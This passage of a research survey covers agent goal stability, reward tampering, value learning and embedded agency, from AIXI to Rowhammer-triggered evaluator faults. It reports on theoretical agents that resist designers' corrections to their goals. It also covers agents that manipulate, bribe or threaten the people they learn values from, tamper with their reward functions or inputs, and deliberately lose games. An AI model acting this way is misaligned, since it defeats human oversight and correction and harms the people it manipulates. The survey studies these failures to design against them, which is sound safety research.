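| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent assigns the maximum utility of 1 to every future game. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can do better, because utilities in their model never exceed 1 and the discounted sum therefore never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards the agent may be indifferent to what happens to it. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps receiving this utility, and people might find it hard to stop.

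The ignorant agent expects to win 60% of its games either way, because it does not realise that the command would change how it plays. It therefore has no motive to change its goal or to avoid changing it by accident. Everitt and colleagues also count physical damage as self-modification. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy, and an ignorant agent would leave that effect out of its plans.

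The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly after the change and judges that outcome by its current goal of winning. The main theorem is that if this agent's first policy maximises the realistic value function, every later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers adopting a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting this policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. The agent's next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at the following step.

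Hibbard had proved a weaker result, because his agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. In effect, he showed that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself, which holds even for ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. It also allows useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise exactly what the theorem measures. The assumptions therefore need examining. The agent must know what each modification would do, its first policy must be exactly optimal, and its observations must not depend on its modifications.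 Everitt and colleagues consider the last assumption reasonable if the agent's internals keep some integrity. A machine with faulty memory or mistaken beliefs about its own circuits may not meet these conditions.

The theorem also does not rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Like the delusion box, this would change the input to the utility function but not the function itself.

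Even where the theorem applies, its result can be undesirable. If programmers try to correct a mistake in a formal goal, a realistic agent will resist, because pursuing the corrected goal would score worse under the mistaken one. If learning works by replacing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent will turn itself into an agent that does not learn. It may also stop exploring its environment when exploration would lower its expected utility.

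### Agents that avoid learning their values

A value learner of Dewey's kind has no single utility function to protect. But its actions affect the evidence it learns from, so it may be able to choose which values it learns. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection (*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, 2015). An agent that learns by asking people questions could wait until they are tired, ask leading questions, or choose people who will give the answer it prefers. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions.

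Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask people which function is correct. If it does not ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

If the agent asks, it is equally likely to hear either answer, and it will act on what it hears. A sensible design scores each future by the values the agent would know to be correct in that future. Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. A careless design scores both futures by the agent's present mixture of values. Asking is worth only 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1, so the agent refuses to ask. Judging the future by present values protected the chess player's goal, but here it prevents the agent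 from learning.

The sensible design works much like Dewey's formula. It weights each utility function u by P(C(u) | w), where C(u) is the statement that u is correct and w is the world the agent ends up in.

This design still fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that people would say "cake". Asking is worth 1, since the agent would then value only cake and bake one. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly split until somebody tells it otherwise. So it doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would instead sacrifice some utility to be told "cake".

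Ordinary beliefs do not work this way. Somebody who knows that tomorrow's forecast will convince them that rain is coming should already expect rain. Armstrong wants the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u)).

The agent can still change its mind, but it cannot expect any action to shift its values in a particular direction. If it knew that people would say "cake", it would already value cake and gain nothing by not asking.

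Armstrong then shows that this rule is not enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to produce three of the easy thing, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But a reliable person is about to tell it that the right value is the hard one. It would then produce one of the hard thing, worth 1, so it avoids listening. The rule does not forbid this, because cake and death each keep an average probability of 0.5. The agent has changed only how its values depend on a fact, namely which thing is easy. Armstrong therefore requires the same balance given any fact h:

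E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

He does not know how to build an agent that satisfies this condition and allows that it may be too strong to be useful.

His alternative is to compensate the agent for any change in its values. The agent maximises a utility function u until a signal switches it to another function, v. After the switch, it maximises v plus a constant. The constant is the score it would have expected under u without the switch, minus the score it expects under v. If these are 10 and 4, its expected score after the switch is 4 + (10 − 4) = 10, the same as if it had never switched. The agent therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch. The comparison only makes sense if the signal has at least a tiny chance of failing.

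This agent never manipulates the signal, but it also has no reason to protect it. It might allow the machinery that updates its values to decay, or build helpers without such machinery. Armstrong also accepts that the agent would sacrifice anything it might value after the switch for a tiny gain beforehand.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) treats these problems more generally. It studies an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. The paper describes the learning process as a rule, P(R | h), which gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

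A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function that it expects to learn, averaged over all histories that the policy may lead to. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. This means that there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ, and that

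P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a reward function. The best achievable score is 10 under the banker reward and 1 under the doctor reward. If the parents always agree and each answer is equally likely, asking either parent reveals a fact the child cannot change. The child's best expected score is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

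Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child gets 10 by asking the mother. This process is riggable, because the child chooses the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child has no reason to find out which career is better.

A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions.

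| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score under the banker reward | 9 | 10 |
| Score under the doctor reward | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either reward function. But if the child asks him, the doctor reward applies and the score is 1, while if the child asks the mother, the banker reward applies and the score is 9. The child therefore asks the mother, accepting a loss under both reward functions to make the banker reward apply.

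Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind. An agent with a riggable process will accept one under at least one relabelling of the reward functions. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others in a consistent linear way and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. A riggable process may therefore cause no certain loss with its current reward functions, but could cause one with different ones.

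Preventing rigging does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Whether or not it does this, white and black each have a one-half chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and then deliberately loses.

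Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that produces the same expected reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same optimal behaviour. Some uninfluenceable process would therefore also make the chess player lose on purpose. With an uninfluenceable process, the agent learns about facts it cannot change, but the rule that turns those facts into values can still be wrong.

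### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If somebody tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can learn what the function is but can't change it. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own message. To prevent this, the instruction can refer to what somebody would have written if the agent had stayed off. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what the person would have written.

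In general, the designers choose a fixed default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues try this on the child's problem in a small grid. The money and the stethoscope are next to the starting point, on opposite sides. The mother is further away than the father, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the default policy the agent walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table compares an agent that adopts the first answer it hears with a counterfactual agent, which maximises the reward function the mother would give it.

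| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows this | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the agent knows this | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, because he is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

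In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but still has to make a detour to hear it. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor" but never asks, so its goal stays half "banker". Armstrong's agent avoids the question about cake in much the same way. Agents that learned by trial and error learned the same routes.

QACI resembles the last envelope because it also depends on what someone would have written in different circumstances. But Armstrong and colleagues' model fixes the environment before the agent picks its policy, so it leaves out the acausal influence an AI might have on Christiano's imagined deliberator.

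To make a process uninfluenceable, its designers must also settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even in the child's problem, the designers must define "asking" and "parent" in a way the agent cannot reinterpret.

### Removing the motive to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses cause-and-effect diagrams to compare several remedies. The variables in each diagram include the agent's actions and rewards, and arrows run from each variable to those it can directly affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. Even with such a chain, the agent may have no reason to influence it, because an arrow shows only that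 an effect is possible.

An agent could tamper with its reward function or with that function's inputs. For example, if a manufacturer sends wireless updates to a machine's reward function, the machine might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

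A grid containing rocks and diamonds serves as their example. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, and the reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area).

The settings a and b mistakenly start out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a person in the grid, the person corrects them to a = 1 and b = −1. The agent can also flip each setting by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both a and b to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

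One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Schmidhuber had proposed for his Gödel machine. At each step, the agent scores the whole future with its current reward function. Later changes to the function cannot raise this score directly, but they can still affect what the agent will do. Designers can therefore choose between two versions.

The first version plans for such changes, as the realistic agent does. In the grid, it avoids both the person and the squares that change the settings, and keeps collecting rocks. The second version plans as if it would keep its current reward function forever, as the ignorant agent does. It neither avoids the person nor touches the settings, so the person corrects the mistake and the agent collects diamonds.

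An agent that plans for changes to its goal will protect the goal from accidents, but also from its designers. If it ignores possible changes, the designers can correct the goal, but the agent takes no precautions against accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designers, depending on whether protecting the goal or being able to correct it matters more. For a formal goal, that depends partly on how confident the designers are that they wrote it correctly.

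Both versions need a reward function that affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, and not on later settings of the reward function. The version that plans for changes also needs a reward function that carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something from people's reactions. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions will often hold only in part.

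The other remedies use uninfluenceable learning. A direct learner treats the reward function people intend as an unknown fact and uses what they say and do as evidence about it. If it knows the person in the grid is trustworthy, it visits them as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. Similar conditions must hold for this evidence. It must not directly affect the world or the reward, and it must be informative only about what people intend.

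A direct learner also needs a rule for how likely people are to provide each piece of evidence under each possible intention. The designers have to write this rule, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the rule from experience. A common choice is to assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption may be wrong if the agent has tampered with the evidence. With a bad rule, the agent may also decide that a genuine correction is uninformative and ignore it.

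With the counterfactual design from the envelope example, designers don't have to write this rule. The agent learns from experience how people update its reward function, and predicts what the function would have become if the agent had followed a safe policy. In the grid, a safe policy is to go to the person and stay there. The agent predicts that the person would then have corrected the settings, so it collects diamonds. This works only if people's updates have stable causes that the agent can learn and that operate the same way under the safe policy. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under that policy, such as one they make in response to something the agent has just done.

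Uninfluenceable learners can prepare for several possible reward functions at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. But they still have a motive to learn what people want, and they might forcefully interrogate people to find out. Both designs can also require a lot of computation.

Everitt and colleagues offer separate design principles for input tampering. They note that Hibbard had shown how a utility function over a model solves the delusion box problem only in specific cases. They write that combining the principles for reward functions and for inputs can remove the agent's motive for both kinds of tampering, however capable the agent is.

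This claim concerns agents that learn while they act, though Everitt and colleagues expect much of it to carry over to agents trained beforehand. It also depends on designers being able to say which part of the world is the reward function. In the grid, two squares hold the settings only because the designers labelled them that way. In a physical computer, the reward function shares its memory, power supply and circuits with everything else the machine does, so it is much harder to pick out.

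## Agents that have a wrong model of their own hardware

An agent in a physical computer has to work out which parts of the world it consists of. If it gets this wrong, it can destroy itself, neglect the circuits that evaluate its goal, or misread what people tell it, even if it has the goal its designers intended. Much of the work on this problem starts from AIXI, whose equations place the agent outside the world.

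### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read its actions so far and print the observations and rewards it receives. It weights these programs by the universal prior, considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest expected reward.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. The paper calls such an agent a Cartesian dualist because the agent treats its mind as separate from the physical world.

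AIXI cannot correct this belief by learning. Its hypotheses cover every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that only rise toward the true values. AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments, so none of them can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the hypotheses therefore also exclude environments in which another agent runs AIXI.

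*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) argues that limiting AIXI to small programs does not help much. If an agent considers about a million programs, each up to 20 bits long, and runs each for at most 1,000 steps per turn, it may need about a billion steps per turn. Any program that simulates the agent's surroundings in full must also simulate the agent. That takes far more than 1,000 steps, so the agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

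### The falling anvil

Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. According to LessWrong's *Anvil Problem*, he reasoned that AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing its own computation. He expected the same of AIXItl, a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs it uses.

Suppose AIXI controls a robot, the computer running AIXI is in the robot's head, and an anvil is about to fall on it. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict what the camera and the reward channel will send next. One program may predict a black picture and no reward. Another may predict a clearer view of the laboratory because the blow will knock a dirty lens out of the way. But AIXI's equation assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later turn, even if the anvil destroys the computer.

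Researchers disagree about how badly this affects AIXI's model of death. One AIXI specialist argued that the end of all observations is in practice the same as a black picture and the worst reward forever, which AIXI can represent. The mathematics also allows an interaction to end. Others object that AIXI's observations have never ended before, so a program that ends them just after the anvil lands needs extra instructions. If these take 12 bits, the program has 1/4,096 of the weight of an otherwise identical program that continues them.

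Damage, such as an anvil denting the computer and scrambling its memory, is harder to represent than death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) considers giving AIXI a scanner that reads the state of each of its transistors. AIXI could learn to predict the readings perfectly, but it would still assume that its next action will follow from an accurate memory of everything it has received, when its decisions actually depend on whatever its memory cells contain.

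### Learning from near misses

An agent that destroys itself learns nothing from the experience, so its trainers would have to teach it with near misses. They could punish AIXI whenever it goes near an anvil or the edge of a cliff. Suppose the punishment for going to the edge is 5, and AIXI assigns a 1% probability to a reward of 1,000 at the bottom. The expected value of jumping is 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5, so AIXI jumps. Bensinger estimates that to prevent this reliably, the trainers might have to make AIXI expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could otherwise earn.

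AIXI would also be learning what its trainers punish, which may not include every danger. It might notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and try going over the cliff when nobody is there. Punishing it for tampering with its memory would teach it little if the tampering erased its memory of the punishment.

Some of these difficulties affect any learner. One commenter on Bensinger's essay wrote that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his own children if their parents had not watched them. Another imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. After losing one machine, AIXI would find it could no longer see or act there, and it might then protect the others. It could learn to avoid this kind of destruction without representing itself as a physical thing.

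A modified version of AIXI can learn from harmless tampering with its computer. Suppose engineers interfere with the computer so that AIXI chooses to raise its left arm but the right arm goes up. The modified version recalculates what it would have chosen and compares this with what its camera shows. It learns that interference with the computer can break the link between its choices and its movements, so it can infer that an anvil dropped on the computer might break the link permanently. One natural extension of AIXI to this case learns less, because it treats the wrong movement as a poor choice by someone else who briefly took control.

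The modified version provably does as well under such interference as ordinary AIXI would in a game that sometimes changes the player's button presses, but the proof assumes that the agent remembers its observations and recalculates its choices correctly. If the fault is in the circuits that evaluate the goal, the recalculated choice may be wrong too, leaving the agent with nothing reliable to compare its behaviour with.

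### Putting the agent inside the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the barrier between agent and world in two steps. First, they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each turn the agent proposes its next code, but the environment decides what that code will be. A separate machine still runs the code. In the second step, the environment also takes over running the code, so the agent has only as much time and memory as its world provides.

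Let sₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t, and s₁…sₜ its history. The value of a history is then

V(s₁…sₜ₋₁) = Σ P(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(s₁…sₜ) + V(s₁…sₜ)],

where the sum runs over all possible next contents, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of step t. The equation contains no separate actions, because whatever the agent does is part of how the world develops. The only choice left is the initial program, s₁, which the designers pick from all programs up to a certain length.

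Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent made of cells in the Game of Life. One pattern of cells is its "heart", and the agent gets a utility of 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. Suppose an exposed heart has a 10% chance of destruction at each step and a shielded one has a 2% chance. The exposed heart lasts 10 steps on average and the shielded one 50, so the program that builds the shield scores higher under the equation. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that its memory will be damaged or that people will give it better code.

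The equation requires P, a probability distribution over how the universe develops, including the universe's effects on the agent. Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into P. Soares objects that anyone who can supply P has already described what they believe about the world, so the equation explains little about how an agent inside the world should learn. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

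Soares divides the task into two problems. The first, naturalized induction, is how an agent should learn about a universe that computes it. Measuring success requires deciding which universes the agent might be in, how likely each one is, and what counts as learning well. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent should get credit for building a better sensor or for making its surroundings easier to predict.

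The second problem is how such an agent should act. Soares illustrates it with a game in which a box gives an agent one prize for action P and ten for action X, which cracks the box open. Working out how to perform X takes an enormous computation, and the box destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot. One agent might overheat and get nothing, while another that also chooses X finds an efficient shortcut, stays cool and gets ten prizes. AIXI's hypotheses calculate a reward from the actions an agent sends, so they leave out the heat it produces while deciding.

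The agent also has to work out what would happen if it acted differently. This is simple for AIXI, which can feed any action into a program and read the result. But a deterministic agent inside a deterministic world will produce only one action, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what it means to suppose that it produces another.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), connects these difficulties. It contrasts Alexei, who stands outside his environment as AIXI does, with Emmy, who is part of hers. Emmy has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than the world she has to understand, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

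Demski and Garrabrant derive four research problems from this. Emmy needs a way to compare actions when she is part of what she is predicting. She also needs a model of a world too large to fit in her head. She must be able to trust her future selves or successors to pursue her goals, and the parts of her mind must not work against one another. The survey describes these obstacles but offers no finished design. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* adds that more computing power would not be enough, because AIXI's success also depends on having the true world among its hypotheses.

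### An agent that predicts its own performance

Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, takes a more practical approach. An agent with a small computer cannot simulate what it would do with a bigger one, so Hibbard has it learn from its record. For each past step i, the agent calculates how well things went from then until the present step t:

value(i) = [u(i) + γu(i+1) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱu(t)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹).

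The division makes short and long records comparable. With γ = 0.5 and utilities of 0.4 and 0.8, the value is (0.4 + 0.4)/0.75, or about 1.07. The agent treats these values as additional observations and learns one model that predicts both the values and events in the world. It then picks the action with the highest predicted value.

If values have risen after every memory upgrade, the agent can predict that another upgrade will raise them. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. Similarly, if values had fallen after mild overheating, the agent could learn to keep its computer cool. The agent's record would never include fatal damage to its own machine, but it might learn about such damage from what happens to other machines. The method also depends on the agent calculating its past values correctly, which a damaged machine may not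 do.

### Embedded versions of AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter analyse a more direct change, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as free choices and predicts only the observations that follow. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and observations, so the laws that explain its observations can also explain its actions.

This causes trouble even in a trivial environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. A person would quickly see the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that an adversary could choose the actions so that joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer.

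It helps to rescale the universal prior's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1. They normally add up to less because some programs never print another digit. If they are 0.3 for a 0 and 0.5 for a 1, dividing both by 0.8 gives 0.375 and 0.625. With this small correction, the agent eventually learns any deterministic environment among its hypotheses, even if an adversary chooses its actions. Nobody has shown whether this also works in environments that involve chance. Joint AIXI may never choose the adversary's actions on its own, so the failure may not matter in practice.

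Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers proposed in 2015. It gives both the agent and the programs it considers access to an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may also consult it, so the agent can consider worlds containing agents like itself. A computer can approximate one such oracle ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how close the approximation is. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would judge an upgrade to its own hardware.

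### Which computations the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one and prepares for the worst of them. Episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), an interview with Kosoy, discusses an agent that sees one digit a day and can predict the even-numbered digits but knows nothing about the others. Suppose a bet pays 10 if the next odd-numbered digit is 1 and loses 5 if it is 0. An agent that considers both equally likely expects to gain 2.5 and accepts. An infra-Bayesian agent considers the worst case, a loss of 5, and refuses. It can use what it knows about one part of the world without assuming it knows the rest, which suits an agent much smaller than its world.

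In Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the physical state of the universe. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. Suppose an agent has not yet worked out 17 × 23. If the number on a calculator's display depends on the product, that suggests the calculator is computing it. A number painted on a wall would be the same whatever the product was.

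This comparison requires the agent to leave the result open without assigning it probabilities. With ordinary probability distributions, the bridge transform more or less implies that the universe is always running every program, but with infra-Bayesian ones, the agent can look for where in the universe its own program is running. In principle, it could then also represent the possibility that a damaged chip has stopped computing the agent's goal.

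The theory does not let an agent count an additional running computation as bad in itself. Kosoy considers this hard to reconcile with human preferences, because most people would object to a computation that simulates someone's torture. Every way around the problem that Kosoy knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. The theory also offers no general way to learn about the physical world by experiment, because one irreversible mistake can end the learning, just as the anvil does.

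### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent that discovers what it is made of may have to replace its whole model of the world. If the agent's goal no longer has a clear meaning in the new model, as with Soares's diamond machine, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. AIXI avoids such a crisis because its goal refers to observations, which every model has to predict, but de Blanc wants goals that refer to the world itself.

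He proposes translating the goal automatically, and tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its model of the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The translation gives each new cell a probability of corresponding to each old one, and a second translation does the reverse. To test them, the agent translates a new cell into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc's program starts from random translations and adjusts them step by step to reduce the total mismatch. The table gives the best result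 of ten runs and adds a second goal to show how the method treats a cell in the middle.

| New cell | Corresponding old cells | Value if the goal is old cell 4 | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as hoped, and the agent goes to the right end. With the second goal, the agent prefers the cell next to the right end but values the middle cell about half as much. This is hard to call right or wrong because whoever wrote the goal never considered a middle cell.

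The translation also loses information, because the old model has only four cells and the new one has five. In the new model, an agent that moves right from cell 2 ends up in cell 3. In the old model, the same move leads from old cell 2 to old cell 3, which translates back to new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283 and to new cell 4 with a probability of 0.715.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It covers only models with finitely many states and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements. The runs reached several different solutions, so the result can depend on where the search starts.

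The method compares only how things behave and what the sensors detect. Suppose a new model contains both people and simulations that respond exactly as people do. If the old model had a single concept for both, the comparison cannot show which one the goal referred to.

### What this means for value learning

A value learner with a wrong model of itself may fail to protect the hardware that evaluates its goal. Suppose its plans are worth 80 if this evaluator works and nothing if heat damages it. The chance of damage is 20% without cooling and zero with it, and cooling costs 1. The agent should pay for cooling, because the expected value is 80 − 1 = 79 with cooling and 0.8 × 80 = 64 without it. An agent that believes nothing can alter its evaluator expects 79 with cooling and 80 without it, so it doesn't pay.

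If the agent gives damage a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise that probability, because updating multiplies zero by another number. The agent might still learn that bad outcomes follow when its computer gets hot, and so cool it. But a damaged evaluator can return high scores for bad outcomes, and the agent would see nothing wrong. The 2016 theorem on self-modification does not cover this case, because it assumes that an agent knows what every change to itself would do.

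This ignorance has one advantage, because an agent that doesn't know its evaluator can change has, like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, no reason to stop its designers from correcting it. But it could still tamper with anything it models as outside itself, such as the button people press to reward AIXI.

An agent can also draw the boundary between itself and the world in the wrong place, and so misjudge what counts as evidence about people. Suppose a woman is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the agent's record of her answer is normally right 99% of the time. If the record contains "tea", the agent is 99% sure she wants tea. But if there is a 30% chance that a fault has replaced the record with a random answer, the probability is only 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 84%. An agent that treats its memory as infallible will still be 99% sure.

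Joint AIXI carries a different risk because it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its own actions. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, people want tea and the agent brings tea 90% of the time, while under the second, people want coffee and the agent brings tea 30% of the time. If the agent brings tea, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. That may be reasonable if the agent brought tea because of something people did, but if it did so because of a memory fault, it has mistaken the fault for evidence about people.

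People may be part of the evaluator, since an agent that learns from their judgements can raise its score by changing how they judge. Hibbard therefore has his self-modelling agent compare how people would rate the same events before and after an action. If an action would raise their rating from 3 to 9, the increase comes from changing the people, and the agent scores the action as 0.

Hibbard offers three versions of this rule. The strictest forbids any increase in the ratings at any later step, another forbids an increase on average, and the third forbids an increase on average when later changes are given more weight. Suppose an action changes the ratings by −4, +1 and +1 over three steps. The strictest rule rejects it. The average rule allows it, because the changes add up to −2. The weighted rule rejects it, because 1 × (−4) + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 1, which is positive.

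These rules apply to past actions, and the agent has to generalise from them to new ones. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent's model will prevent every future action that corrupts human values, and suggests estimating the probability of failure instead. Even that estimate would have little evidence behind it for actions unlike any in the agent's record.

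## The argument that a search could find inputs that make the hardware misreport the goal

An AI might trigger a fault in its own evaluator just by scoring a plan, before it acts in the world. In *chantiel's shortform*, the LessWrong user chantiel described how this could happen even if programmers have a correct mathematical specification of what they want and write correct code to evaluate it. The computer's memory could have a physical weakness that is triggered when the computer scores one particular description of a possible world. The machine would then return 999999999 for a world that is worthless under the specification.

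The weakness chantiel had in mind is Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and a program that accesses one row very rapidly can flip bits in the rows beside it. Attackers can use these flips to run their own code. A program that scores descriptions of worlds reads different parts of its memory for different descriptions, so an unusual description might accidentally produce a harmful pattern of accesses.

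At first chantiel wrote that the AI would "hack" its utility function, and one reader pictured an AI deliberately attacking itself. In the clarified version, the AI scores a description of a worthless world, its unaltered code returns a wrong number, and the AI tries to bring about that world because of the number.

### A planning loop with one faulty input

To illustrate this, chantiel wrote a short planning loop. For each plan, the loop predicts the world that would result and scores that world. It keeps the plan if the score is the highest so far. For simplicity, chantiel assumes the AI knows exactly which world each plan leads to.

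Suppose the AI considers four plans, and correct scores run from 0 to 100. One plan, painting every roof grey, is worthless, but the description of a world with grey roofs triggers the hardware fault.

| New plan | Score under the specification | Score the machine returns | Best plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a forest | 60 | 60 | Plant a forest |
| Cure a disease | 80 | 80 | Cure a disease |
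| Paint every roof grey | 0 | 999,999,999 | Paint every roof grey |
| Dig wells | 90 | 90 | Paint every roof grey |

The AI paints the roofs, although digging wells is the best plan under the specification.

At every comparison in the loop, the computer scores both the new plan and the best plan so far. This protects against a fault that happens only once, because the grey roofs would score 0 at the next comparison and the wells would win. Storing the best score to save time would remove this protection. It also fails if the description triggers the fault every time, as chantiel supposes.

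A more realistic AI is uncertain what its plans will lead to, which can make the problem worse. Suppose an otherwise useless plan has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the world with grey roofs. Its expected utility is 0.000001 × 999,999,999, or about 1,000, so the AI would also prefer this plan to digging wells.

Faults could corrupt an AI's beliefs in the same way. If a program calculates how likely each model of the world is to be correct, a search for the most probable model might find one that makes the program return a probability of 1.

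### The chance of meeting a faulty input

Let p be the probability that a description makes the machine return a false score high enough to win. Each description is then harmless with probability 1 − p. If the descriptions are independent of each other, N of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of meeting at least one faulty input is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Faulty inputs (p) | A million plans | A billion plans | A trillion plans |
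|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
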